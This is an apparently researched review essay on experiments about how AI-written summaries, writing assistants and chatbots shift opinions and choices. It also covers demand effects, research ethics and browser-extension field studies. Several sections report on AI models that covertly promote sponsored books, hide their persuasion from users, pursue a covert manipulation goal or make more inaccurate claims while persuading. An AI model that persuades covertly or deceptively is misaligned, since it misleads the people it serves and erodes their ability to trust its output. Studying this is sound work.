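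A tool that drafts whole paragraphs could be more influential than one that completes sentences, because people often leave its text alone. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study in which 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political proposals and an AI model turned each person's rating, notes or draft into a finished paragraph. Participants could edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways. The researchers did not assign the paragraphs a slant, and participants may have left them alone because they were accurate. But if a paragraph did lean to one side, few people would probably correct it.

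There is some evidence of slant in AI summaries of documents, but little about how it affects readers. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared news summaries from 27 models with ones written by people and found that the AI versions often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis or omission that favours an interpretation. Rates were particularly high for science and public health. The study did not test whether reading the summaries changed people's opinions.

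AI can also affect how people behave in meetings. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent gave people feedback on including others before a meeting. They reported more influence on how they took part than a control group did, though they knew they were getting advice.

Slanted meeting notes would be a better test of unchosen exposure. Researchers could write two accurate summaries of the same discussion, one stressing a proposal's drawbacks and the other its benefits, and ask people who missed the meeting whether to approve it. A similar test for coding tools could vary which company's software the assistant suggests. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students revising a proposal decided which of eight AI suggestions to use, four of them sound and four deliberately flawed. Researchers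 could easily adapt this design by replacing the flawed suggestions with slanted ones.

Meeting notes could be more influential than the summaries on a shop page. Shoppers in Wang and colleagues' study largely abandoned a misleading summary once they had read the reviews, but someone who missed a meeting may have only the notes to rely on.

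## What mock interfaces show that persuasive chats do not

In the mock-interface experiments so far, people encountered AI text while browsing, shopping or writing. In the best-known research on AI persuasion, researchers instead pay people to discuss a set topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. These conversations can shift opinions a good deal, but it is unclear how many people would have them without being paid.

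### The chat-based persuasion task

The largest study of this kind is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In its three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with the model, and then rated it again. They could stop after two rounds and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes.

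In the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 9 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot built to be as persuasive as possible would move people 15.9 points, or 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. The best predictor of persuasiveness was the number of checkable claims the model made.

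Lin, Czarnek and colleagues used the same method on voters in a December 2025 *Nature* study. They recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 2.3 points, Czarnek told Science in Poland.

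The 3.9-point shift is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, who worked on the research, told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect". In experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points.

These are all changes in stated opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured what people did. They had 14,779 UK adults talk to a chatbot for about seven minutes. The treatment group discussed one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and the control group discussed something neutral. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. The persuasive conversations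 raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used new persuasion strategies.

### How much more realistic are mock interfaces?

Mock interfaces could be closer to ordinary life than these conversations in six ways. The user has another goal, competing information is on the same page, the user can skip the AI text, the text is short, nobody announces an aim to persuade, and software can record clicks and choices. The table shows which of these features are present in four of the designs described earlier: the search page by Xu and colleagues, the shop page by Wang and colleagues, the writing assistant by Jakesch and colleagues, and the answer boxes by Epstein and colleagues.

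| Feature | Search summary | Shop summary | Writing assistant | Answer box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's goal | None, only to browse | Judge a product for a friend | Write a post | Research two candidates |
| Competing information on the page | Twelve mixed results | Reviews, but at a separate stage | None | Thirty results over five pages |
| User can skip the AI text | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Length of AI text | About 100 words | About 90 words for the camera | Two or more sentences, many times | A few sentences |
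| Aim to persuade left unannounced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour recorded | Time on page | None, only ratings | Every keystroke | Clicks and search time |

Having another goal matters because it competes for the user's attention. The writing-assistant experiment reproduces this best, since participants had a post to finish and could finish it without help. But in all four experiments, the participants' task concerned the same subject as the opinion the researchers measured. In real life, people often come across a subject by accident, such as when someone looking for a yoghurt recipe notices a paragraph about raw milk. None of the experiments tested this kind of exposure.

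A stronger point in favour of the mock search page is that it included competing information. The slanted summary appeared alongside headlines that contradicted it, whereas a chatbot can present its case for nine minutes with no opposing source on the screen. Xu and colleagues' participants could not open the results, but many users of real search pages probably see only headlines and previews too. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) uses a statistical model of real searches to estimate that an AI Overview roughly halves the odds of clicking a result, with a somewhat smaller reduction for longer queries. It also estimates that an overview raises the odds that the user ends the session, though much less when the query is a question. People who get overviews may differ in what they want to know, so the overview may not cause the whole difference. Wang and colleagues'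 shop page was unrealistic in the opposite way, because everyone had to see the reviews.

People could not skip the AI text on the shop page, and they mostly cannot in chats. Participants in the *Science* study had to complete two rounds. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the survey kept people on the chat page for at least 30 seconds and moved them on after 500 seconds. Someone who wants to ignore a chatbot can type one-word replies, but the messages keep coming. On the mock search page, people could look further down, and about a quarter of those whose page had a summary did not report reading it, so the measured effect already reflects some inattention.

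The chat experiments suggest that a short text need not have much less influence than a long conversation. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models wrote an average of 294 words per reply when their length was not limited. The researchers then limited them to about 50 words and made them wait around a minute and a half before replying, to match the human debaters they were competing against. The conversations had about as many rounds as before, so the models wrote roughly a sixth as much. Their effect fell by 4.2 points, from about 14 to 10, which means they kept about 70% of it.

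In the *Science* study, some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message moved opinions by 6.1 points, two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Assuming a standard deviation of about 30, which would be typical for a 100-point scale, that is 0.2 SD. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect, 0.25 SD, for a summary half as long. The comparison is rough because the topics and participants were different, but it gives no reason to dismiss a summary for being short.

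Researchers did not announce the aim to persuade in any of the four mock designs, but they also withhold it in some chat experiments. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), but Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Researchers can therefore choose whether to keep the aim secret in either format, and that choice may well affect the results. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased.

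Chat research is ahead of mock-interface experiments in recording behaviour. The writing-assistant experiment recorded keystrokes and the answer-box experiment recorded clicks, but these show how people used the tool, and little depended on them. The votes were for an election in another country that was already over, and the shopping was imaginary. Chat researchers have counted real signatures and donations. In the last of the experiments comparing AI with human experts, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

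This matters because opinions may be a poor guide to actions. In the petition experiments, the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a true correlation of 0.5 would still be possible. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that supplying information about the issue was among the best ways of changing opinions and the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, and that the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. A slanted summary might likewise prompt sympathetic readers to act without changing the average attitude, or it might change attitudes without affecting behaviour. We cannot tell which from the four mock designs.

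### What forced exposure removes

The Yale psychologist Carl Hovland addressed a version of this problem in his 1959 paper *Reconciling Conflicting Results Derived from Experimental and Survey Studies of Attitude Change*. He tried to explain why laboratory experiments often changed the opinions of a third to a half of participants, while surveys during real campaigns found that only about 5% of people changed their minds. Hovland attributed much of the gap to exposure, because experimenters had a captive audience while ordinary audiences mostly chose messages they already agreed with. Experimenters also tended to pick subjects on which opinions were easy to change, while surveys asked about deeper commitments.

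In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), the political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson used television to test how much choice matters. They assigned some participants to watch partisan news and gave others a remote control and the option of watching entertainment instead. The programmes had weaker effects on average when people could change the channel. In other experiments, Arceneaux and Johnson asked people what they would prefer to watch and then assigned a programme at random. Partisan news tended to have more influence on those who would rather have watched entertainment. Forced exposure can therefore exaggerate an effect, both because it shows the material to people who would have avoided it and because those people may be easier to persuade than the regular audience.

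Outside an experiment, someone has to agree to discuss immigration with a campaign's chatbot and then keep going for several minutes. Experiments that assign people to the conversation remove that barrier, which may be the largest one. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent people would voluntarily sustain demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey, and the later petition study suggests that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle.

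Google puts AI summaries on the page without asking users, so researchers who assign someone to a page with a summary are making a decision that the search company normally makes. The experiment still removes some choices, such as what to search for, and paying participants makes them more attentive. But it doesn't remove the choice to accept or refuse the exposure, which is central to a political chat, because search users don't have that choice.

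The difference can outweigh a chatbot's greater persuasiveness. In the *Science* study, GPT-4o moved opinion by 9.0 points in a conversation and 6.1 points with the static message. For every 100 people who read the message, a campaign would need 68 conversations to move opinion as far in total (6.1 ÷ 9.0 = 0.68). If 100 people have the message on their screens and only 30 read it, the campaign would need about 20 conversations. This assumes that volunteers respond like paid participants, which Arceneaux and Johnson's results give reason to doubt. Even if they do, it seems optimistic to expect a fifth of the people who come across a campaign's chatbot to spend nine minutes talking to it.

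The argument is weaker for chatbots that people already use for other purposes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of expert persuaders that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of those conversations are about politics. If a company slanted the answers, users would have chosen the conversation without choosing the persuasion. Assigning people to a chat in an experiment would then remove much less of a barrier to exposure.

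### Choosing a book by search or by chat

Shopping assistants are a good example of persuasion inside a conversation that the user wanted anyway. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed a catalogue of real Kindle titles and chose one to receive. Software secretly designated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the rest talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

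| How the system promoted sponsored titles | Chose a sponsored title | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search: placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat: placed first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat: active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat: active persuasion, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat: active persuasion, with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

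Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored title 20% of the time. Placement at the top of the search results had no reliable effect, which fits the independent studies of search rankings better than Epstein's. Switching from search to chat while still relying on placement added 4.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the assistant to persuade people added another 34.4 points.

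The abstract's headline claim that AI persuasion "nearly triples" the rate of choosing sponsored products compares persuasive chat with search placement, so the format and the amount of persuasion change together. Most of the increase evidently comes from the persuasion. The experiments show that arguing for a product works much better than listing it first. They cannot show whether persuasion works better in a chat than in a summary, because they did not test a search page with an AI summary at the top praising the sponsored books.

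Salvi and colleagues measured detection by asking participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the named products that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed nothing. In the active persuasion group, only 22.3% reported bias, but 80% of the products they named were sponsored. In the search group, judging from the figures, about 12% reported bias, and 24% of the products they named were sponsored, little better than guessing. Low detection on the search page is not very alarming, because there was hardly any influence to detect. The chat is more worrying because it changed many people's choices, and more than three quarters of the active persuasion group reported no bias.

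Warnings and labels did not reliably reduce the persuasion, although they doubled the detection score. Telling the assistant to hide its persuasion reduced both the effect and the chance of detection, but it still got nearly twice as many people to choose sponsored books as search placement did.

The choice had small but real consequences, since participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between groups. When the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups and by 1.2 in the search group. Most people who had kept a book kept it again, but the software had picked the sponsored titles at random, so those titles were probably as good as the others on average. A real sponsor might pay to promote books that would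 not sell otherwise, and readers might then regret their choices more.

These experiments have almost every feature that is supposed to be an advantage of mock interfaces. Participants wanted a book, could see alternatives and could ignore the recommendations. The researchers did not tell most groups about the promotion, and they recorded a choice that participants had to live with. This realism comes from the task, and researchers can build it into a chat as easily as into a search page.

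### What a conversation adds

A chatbot can answer questions, adapt its case to the person and respond to objections. To find out how much this helps, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with the static 200-word messages. Conversations were more persuasive by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. The paper gives the GPT-4o gain as 41%, but 2.9 points over the static messages' 6.1 is 48%.

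Tailoring explains little of this, since giving the model personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, added an average of only 0.43 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their result on tailoring fits the larger study fairly well, because an effect of less than half a point would be easy to miss. Their result on interaction is harder to reconcile with it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the earlier work was smaller, but the conversations may also have differed in how much information they contained.

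Responding to objections probably matters more, especially with people who disagree. In the contest with human experts, 48% of the people who initially opposed the assigned position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. A search summary can't answer a reader who thinks "but pasteurisation kills the bacteria" and moves on. A writing assistant can respond to some extent, because its suggestions depend on what the user types.

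A conversation contains more material than a short message, so comparing the two cannot isolate the value of dialogue. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to doing so by having their control group turn over slanted information cards. Their comparison measures how much more at least five rounds of chat achieve than one-sided reading. The chat changed beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that varied with the subject and the country. But the model could introduce claims that were not on the cards, so the comparison still does not fully separate dialogue from content.

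This freedom makes a chatbot persuasive, but it also makes it harder to tell why people changed their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Someone who changes their mind after such a conversation may have learned something true, believed something false or found the model's manner convincing. Xu and colleagues' search page avoids this ambiguity because its summary used only facts that the control group could also see.

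## Demand effects, suspicion and disclosure

A fixed summary makes it easier to trace why people changed their answers, but it can also reveal what the researchers hope to find. After reading a paragraph that lists four benefits of raw milk and no risks, participants asked to rate it from harmful to beneficial may rate it more favourably to help the researchers or because they worry about payment.

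This demand effect happens only if the participant sees that the paragraph favours one side, connects it with the questions, works out which answer would please the researchers, wants to please them, and changes the answer. Someone who guesses that the study tests resistance to misleading AI might rate raw milk lower instead.

The clue is part of the treatment, so the comparison between groups includes any demand it creates:

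measured effect = real effect + demand in the summary group − demand in the control group

If both groups bent their answers equally, the two demand terms would cancel. But the control group's balanced results don't suggest any particular answer.

Benefit summaries raised attitudes by 0.375 points in the search experiment. If participants who guessed the aim and complied each raised their score by 1.5 points, they would have to make up a quarter of the group for demand to explain the whole effect. Among people who saw harm summaries, slightly more than a quarter would have to lower their scores by the same amount.

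### Noticing the text, the slant and the purpose

When researchers report that participants were unaware of a manipulation, they may mean that people did not notice the AI text, did not notice its slant, or did not realize what the study was about.

One participant in the search experiment wrongly denied seeing an AI summary, then wrote to Xu and colleagues afterwards to say they had been focusing on other parts of the page. The summary could still have influenced such a participant.

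People who recognise AI text may still think it is fair, as most users of the slanted writing assistants did. If they notice the slant, they may attribute it to Google, or to AI in general, without suspecting the researchers.

For a demand effect to occur, participants must guess the study's purpose and also recognise which way the AI's text is slanted. Someone who realises that the study tests whether AI summaries sway people, but thinks the summary they read is balanced, can't tell which answer would please the researchers. Few participants in the writing experiments reported noticing a slant, which is some evidence against demand as an explanation, although some may have kept their suspicions to themselves. Xu and colleagues don't report asking participants what they thought the study was for, so their data can't show how many could have adjusted their answers to suit the researchers.

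### Telling participants which answer to give

One way to find out how far people bend their answers is to tell them what the researchers expect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, mostly Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant did one of 11 standard economics tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing in a risky project, or working with or without performance pay.

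In the weak version, some participants read, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more" than they normally would, while others read the same sentence with "less". The strong version began, "You will do us a favor if you", and asked outright for either more or less. De Quidt and colleagues call the gap between the "more" and "less" groups sensitivity. For the weak version, it averaged 0.13 SD, ranging from almost nothing for unpaid work to 0.29 SD for people deciding how much money to return to a partner who had trusted them with it. For the strong version, it averaged 0.6 SD and reached 1.06 SD.

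De Quidt and colleagues use these gaps to put limits on the bias in an ordinary experiment. They assume that an explicit statement pushes people at least as hard as any clue in the experiment itself. If so, the average answer that people would give with no wish to please anyone lies somewhere between the averages of the "less" and "more" groups. For the effect of a treatment, the limits come from combining the worst cases:

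lowest effect = treated group told "lower" − control group told "higher"

highest effect = treated group told "higher" − control group told "lower"

Here is how that would work on the raw milk page, with invented averages based on the real ones. The columns differ by 0.20 points, about 0.13 SD on that scale.

| | Told that researchers expect higher ratings | Told that researchers expect lower ratings |
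|---|---|---|
| Favourable summary | 3.91 | 3.71 |
| No summary | 3.53 | 3.33 |

The lowest possible effect is 3.71 − 3.53 = 0.18 points and the highest is 3.91 − 3.33 = 0.58. The summary would still have changed attitudes, though perhaps by only about half the unadjusted 0.38 points. If participants responded as strongly as they did to the request for a favour, the range would run from −0.58 to 1.34, and the experiment could not rule out that the summary had no effect.

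De Quidt and colleagues tested their method by measuring how much performance pay increased effort. With the weak message, the range between the limits was about 11% of the effect, and even with the strong message the range excluded zero. They also tried a simpler method, giving the treatment and control groups the same message so that both would shift their responses in the same direction. These estimates were within 10% of the ordinary one.

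Neither Xu and colleagues nor Epstein and colleagues, in the repeated-exposure experiments described below, included groups like these. The warning in the autocomplete study came closer, but it told people that the assistant was biased without telling them which answer the researchers expected. The figures in the table are therefore only an illustration. The average of 0.13 SD could also be too low for attitude surveys, because giving away more to please a researcher costs participants money and ticking a different box does not.

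Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested surveys of that kind by repeating five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people from Mechanical Turk and a commercial survey company. The experiments covered news framing, choice of news sources, racial bias in hiring, war between democracies, and welfare (*Online Appendix for "Demand Effects in Survey Experiments"*). In the framing experiment, everyone read that a white supremacist group wanted to hold a rally, and some read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech.

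To test whether people change their answers to help researchers, Mummolo and Peterson randomly gave some participants information about each experiment's purpose beforehand, from a hint to a full statement of the hypothesis. In the hiring experiment, some read that the researchers expected applicants with white-sounding names to get more interviews, and others read the opposite. On average, participants who received this information responded no differently from those who didn't. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants money for answering as the researchers expected. This sometimes changed the results of individual experiments, but it made no detectable difference overall.

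They suggest several reasons. Each participant sees only one version of the material and has to imagine the others, no researcher is in the room to give hints, and many people don't care whether the hypothesis is true. They also cite evidence that treatment effects tend to be smaller among experienced online participants, who should be the best at guessing what researchers want.

Another explanation is that the participants weren't reading, a possibility raised in *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. Inattention would hide demand effects, but it would shrink real effects as well. It is also hard to reconcile with the 0.6 SD response to requests for a favour, since those participants evidently read the requests and changed their behaviour. Most of them were workers on the same website that supplied many of Mummolo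 and Peterson's participants.

Telling participants the hypothesis gives them a much stronger clue than showing them a one-sided summary, so demand effects are unlikely to explain the whole quarter of an SD in the search experiment. They could explain some of it, particularly if attitudes to raw milk are easier to change than attitudes to a rally or a job applicant.

### How researchers hide the purpose, and how they check

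Cover stories are the oldest safeguard against demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson cite an experiment on racial attitudes whose participants were told it was about "people and places in the news". In the mock-interface experiments, Spark Social's users thought they were testing a new social network, and the question about school testing in the first autocomplete survey was hidden among unrelated ones.

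In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang gave users of a mock Twitter feed the distracting task of finding out which of two Australian candidates would better protect the country. Ordinary tweets did not answer the question, and the slant came from two negative news alerts among every 14 tweets. Only 7 of the 322 people who saw slanted feeds seemed to notice any bias.

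Cover stories work less well on people who have heard many of them. By their fifth and sixth experiments, de Quidt and colleagues had nearly run out of active workers on Mechanical Turk and had to let earlier participants return, so only about 36% of the people in those two experiments were new.

Baseline questions are harder to disguise. If a survey asks about fracking, shows a page about fracking and then asks again, even an inattentive participant may see the connection. The second autocomplete experiment dealt with this by collecting opinions weeks earlier, which may be more caution than most studies need. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021, summarised in *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*) found that asking the same question before and after a treatment made estimates more precise without biasing them. Asking beforehand can also discourage people from changing their answers,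 because they may want to look consistent.

Questioning people after every exposure is riskier than questioning them once before and once after. In the repeated-exposure experiments, Epstein and colleagues asked participants the same eight questions about two candidates before showing them any slanted material and again after each of three rounds of it, for a total of 32 answers. By the third round, participants had seen that the researchers kept measuring the same opinions and that the material kept favouring the same candidate. Wang and colleagues' shop experiment raises a similar concern because it asked two questions about each of four products at three stages.

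Support for the favoured candidate grew with each round. The control groups answered just as many questions and barely changed, which shows that repeated questioning alone doesn't move opinions. But this can't rule out demand effects, because the controls saw balanced material and had no favoured candidate to guess. A better test would give two groups three exposures each, questioning one group after every exposure and the other only at the end. If the final shifts matched, the repeated questioning would not have biased the result.

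To check whether participants noticed the bias, Epstein's group asks at the end whether anything about the content "bothered" them and invites them to explain. The researchers avoid the word "bias" because leading questions inflate and distort the answers. Judging by the participants' explanations, 26% of people who saw slanted search rankings noticed the bias, as did 20% of those who heard slanted answers from the mock Alexa.

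The question probably misses people who noticed the slant but didn't mind it. It also measures only awareness of the slant, and participants would need more than that to guess the study's aim. In the group's earlier work with the mock Alexa, 5% of participants suspected bias after one answer and 41% after six in a row. Participants in the newer experiment also heard six answers, but with questions after every two, and only half as many reported bias. The interruptions evidently didn't make people more likely to mention the slant, but they might still have made the study's purpose more obvious.

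Researchers can also ask participants directly what they think the study was about. This question has to come last, and some people will invent a theory just because they were asked. Dropping everyone who guessed correctly and rerunning the comparison can create a new bias. People who saw a glowing summary have more clues about the study's purpose than people who saw no summary, so dropping correct guessers removes more of the sharp or suspicious participants from one group than from the other.

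Recording behaviour avoids some of these problems, since a click or a purchase takes more effort to fake than a rating. The best protection is for people not to realise that anything has changed. In the browser experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), over 95% of participants noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure. Demand can still affect behaviour, however, as it did when De Quidt and colleagues' participants went along with the request for a favour while making choices with real money.

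### When suspicion reduces persuasion

People who sense an attempt to persuade them may resist instead of complying. An experiment then understates the effect the same text would have on someone with no reason to be wary.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, deliberately created suspicion. They recruited 2,144 US adults who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which was told to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

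Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message. Another quarter read a general notice that AI companies try to reduce bias but don't fully succeed. The remaining two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these groups also saw facts and a photograph tying Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party. In that group, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

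Agreement with the mistaken belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message. It fell by 0.93 points among those who read about the training data and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman, so the messages reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34% with no message and 22% with the strongest one. The general notice made no detectable difference, although the margin of error doesn't rule out a reduction of about a sixth.

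Suspicious participants who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued back more than the control group, and they were not noticeably more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign that the message stirred up party loyalty and gave people a reason to defend their views.

Warnings did not detectably reduce the influence of the autocomplete assistant. The two results may not conflict, because a 28% cut in the assistant's effect of roughly 0.4 SD would be 0.11 SD, and the earlier calculation suggests that the autocomplete experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.17 SD or more. On the same assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting the smaller difference would have required about 640 people in each group instead of 274.

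If the difference is real, the content of the warning could plausibly explain it. The autocomplete warning described the assistant as biased, but did not say that it was biased against the reader's own party. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice did not mention a party either, and it did not work. Another possibility is that people can voice their objections in a chat, while a writing assistant supplies words for an essay that they have to finish anyway. If the assistant works by steering what people think about, knowing that it is biased may not help much, especially when each suggestion looks reasonable.

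The chat result could also be partly a demand effect. Someone who reads a paragraph about ChatGPT's hostility to conservatives just before talking to it may conclude that the researchers expect resistance. The general notice, which advises people not to treat AI as a definitive source, gives a similar hint, so its failure to produce the same result counts against this explanation, although the notice is a much weaker hint than a photograph of Altman with Trump.

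To separate these explanations, researchers could use one topic and one model, randomly assign people to a chat, a writing assistant or a search summary, and vary the message within each format. One message should say that the AI favours the participant's own party. This should also reduce persuasion if people resist any biased source, but have little effect or even increase persuasion if party loyalty is responsible. If the same message reduced persuasion in the chat but not in the writing assistant, the difference would probably be due to the format.

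Suspicion may matter more in future than it did in these experiments. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, but that could change as politicians attack AI companies. People might then be more resistant to a summary that looked neutral to participants in 2025.

### Deception, consent and debriefing

Researchers who study unchosen exposure usually have to withhold some information, since people who know a summary is slanted will read it differently. In the repeated-exposure experiments, participants gave informed consent but did not know the researchers had assigned them to material favouring one candidate. The ethics board of Epstein's own institute approved this on the grounds that the participants were anonymous and the risk was minimal.

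Withholding a study's purpose is different from lying about it, and some researchers take great care not to lie. De Quidt and colleagues worried that it would be deceptive to tell participants they expected low investment if their real hypothesis was the opposite. They therefore wrote that they expected low investment from "participants who are shown these instructions". This was true because the instructions included that sentence, which the researchers expected to make people invest less.

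Researchers who tell participants what they expect also have a practical reason to avoid deception, because their method works only if participants believe them. People who are used to being deceived will look for a hidden aim, so each deceptive study can make later honest studies harder to interpret.

DiGiuseppe and Robison used only authentic photographs and facts about Altman, but the material could still mislead because they showed each party's supporters only the half that would annoy them. Afterwards, they told participants that research on the direction of AI bias was still inconclusive.

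The case for correcting false claims is clearest when they concern health, because people may act on them. Xu and colleagues' rule of debriefing participants whose material contained errors can also apply to the control group, since those participants saw the same search results.

Their rule does not cover a summary that is accurate but one-sided. Someone could read only about the risks of fluoridation, come away more hostile to it and receive no correction. A better rule would be to show the other side whenever researchers expect their material to change a belief that affects health. This would take little extra time because the summaries are so short.

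Debriefing may not undo the effect, though. In the autocomplete study, people kept their shifted opinions even when they learned immediately after writing that the assistant was biased. Xu and colleagues debriefed participants at the end, so they could not measure whether debriefing reversed any shift in attitudes. Repeating the three attitude questions after the debriefing would test this.

Telling participants more at the start would reduce the need for correction, but it could make the exposure less realistic, depending on how specific the disclosure is. Telling them in a consent form that AI text can be biased would probably change little, judging by the general notice in the chat experiment. Telling them "the summary you are about to see favours one side" would turn an unchosen encounter into a search for the slant. Mummolo and Peterson argue that hiding the aim may be unnecessary in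 many survey experiments, but their participants learned a hypothesis about a survey, not that a tool in front of them was slanted.

Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning participants to a vague or a full consent form. Suppose full disclosure halved the quarter-SD effect of a search summary. To detect that change by comparing a favourable summary with no summary under each form, they would need about 2,000 people in each of the four groups. Comparing favourable with unfavourable summaries would double the effect, so they would need about 500 people per group, or 2,000 in all, which is the size of the experiment Xu and colleagues have already run.

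## Experiments that alter real search pages and feeds

People using Google for their own purposes have less reason to wonder what a researcher wants to hear. Researchers can study them with a browser extension that, much like an ad blocker, changes a page after it arrives from the company's servers and before the participant sees it.

### How an extension turns a page into an experiment

Agarwal and Sen built an extension that deleted AI Overviews as results pages loaded and moved the other results up to close the gap. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, pages took an average of 2.02 seconds to load with Overviews hidden and 1.97 seconds in the control group. In every group, the extension also logged searches, clicks, scrolling and visits to other websites.

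Google decides which searches get an Overview, so the extension had to record which Overviews it hid. Agarwal and Sen could then compare searches that showed an Overview in the control group with searches that would have shown one in the treatment group. The remaining searches served as a check, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. A difference between the groups there would have pointed to a cause other than the Overviews.

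*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension that reorders feeds on X. The extension intercepts posts before X displays them and sends them to a server. A language model scores the political posts, and the feed then appears in its new order. This adds about three seconds when the feed first opens. The control groups had the same delay, so the delay can't explain any difference between groups.

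### Two weeks without AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen recruited US adults through Prolific in January 2026. They accepted only people who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and the extension checked each person's browsing history to exclude those who rarely searched. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 took part in the experiment. They also dropped 19 people who worked on Google's programme for rating search results, because they might not search like ordinary users.

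For two weeks, 396 participants used Google as usual and 374 used it with Overviews hidden. The extension redirected the other 295 participants' searches to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

The June 2026 revision of the paper covers 68,089 searches by the first two groups, according to PPC Land. About 41% triggered an Overview. In those searches, people averaged 0.62 clicks to outside websites when the extension hid the Overview and 0.37 when they could see it, a fall of 39.8%. The share of searches with no such click rose from 54% to 73%. Overviews did not detectably change clicks on adverts or the number of searches people made, and the groups behaved alike in searches that triggered no Overview.

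Hiding the Overviews did not measurably change satisfaction either. Both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. In the podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal told Seufert that people might have forgotten small conveniences by the time they answered the survey. The result therefore rules out a large loss of satisfaction, but the Overviews may still save a little effort on each search.

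After two weeks, the researchers hid Overviews from the people who had been seeing them and restored them for the others. About 60% of participants had kept the extension, and Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent with those from the first period.

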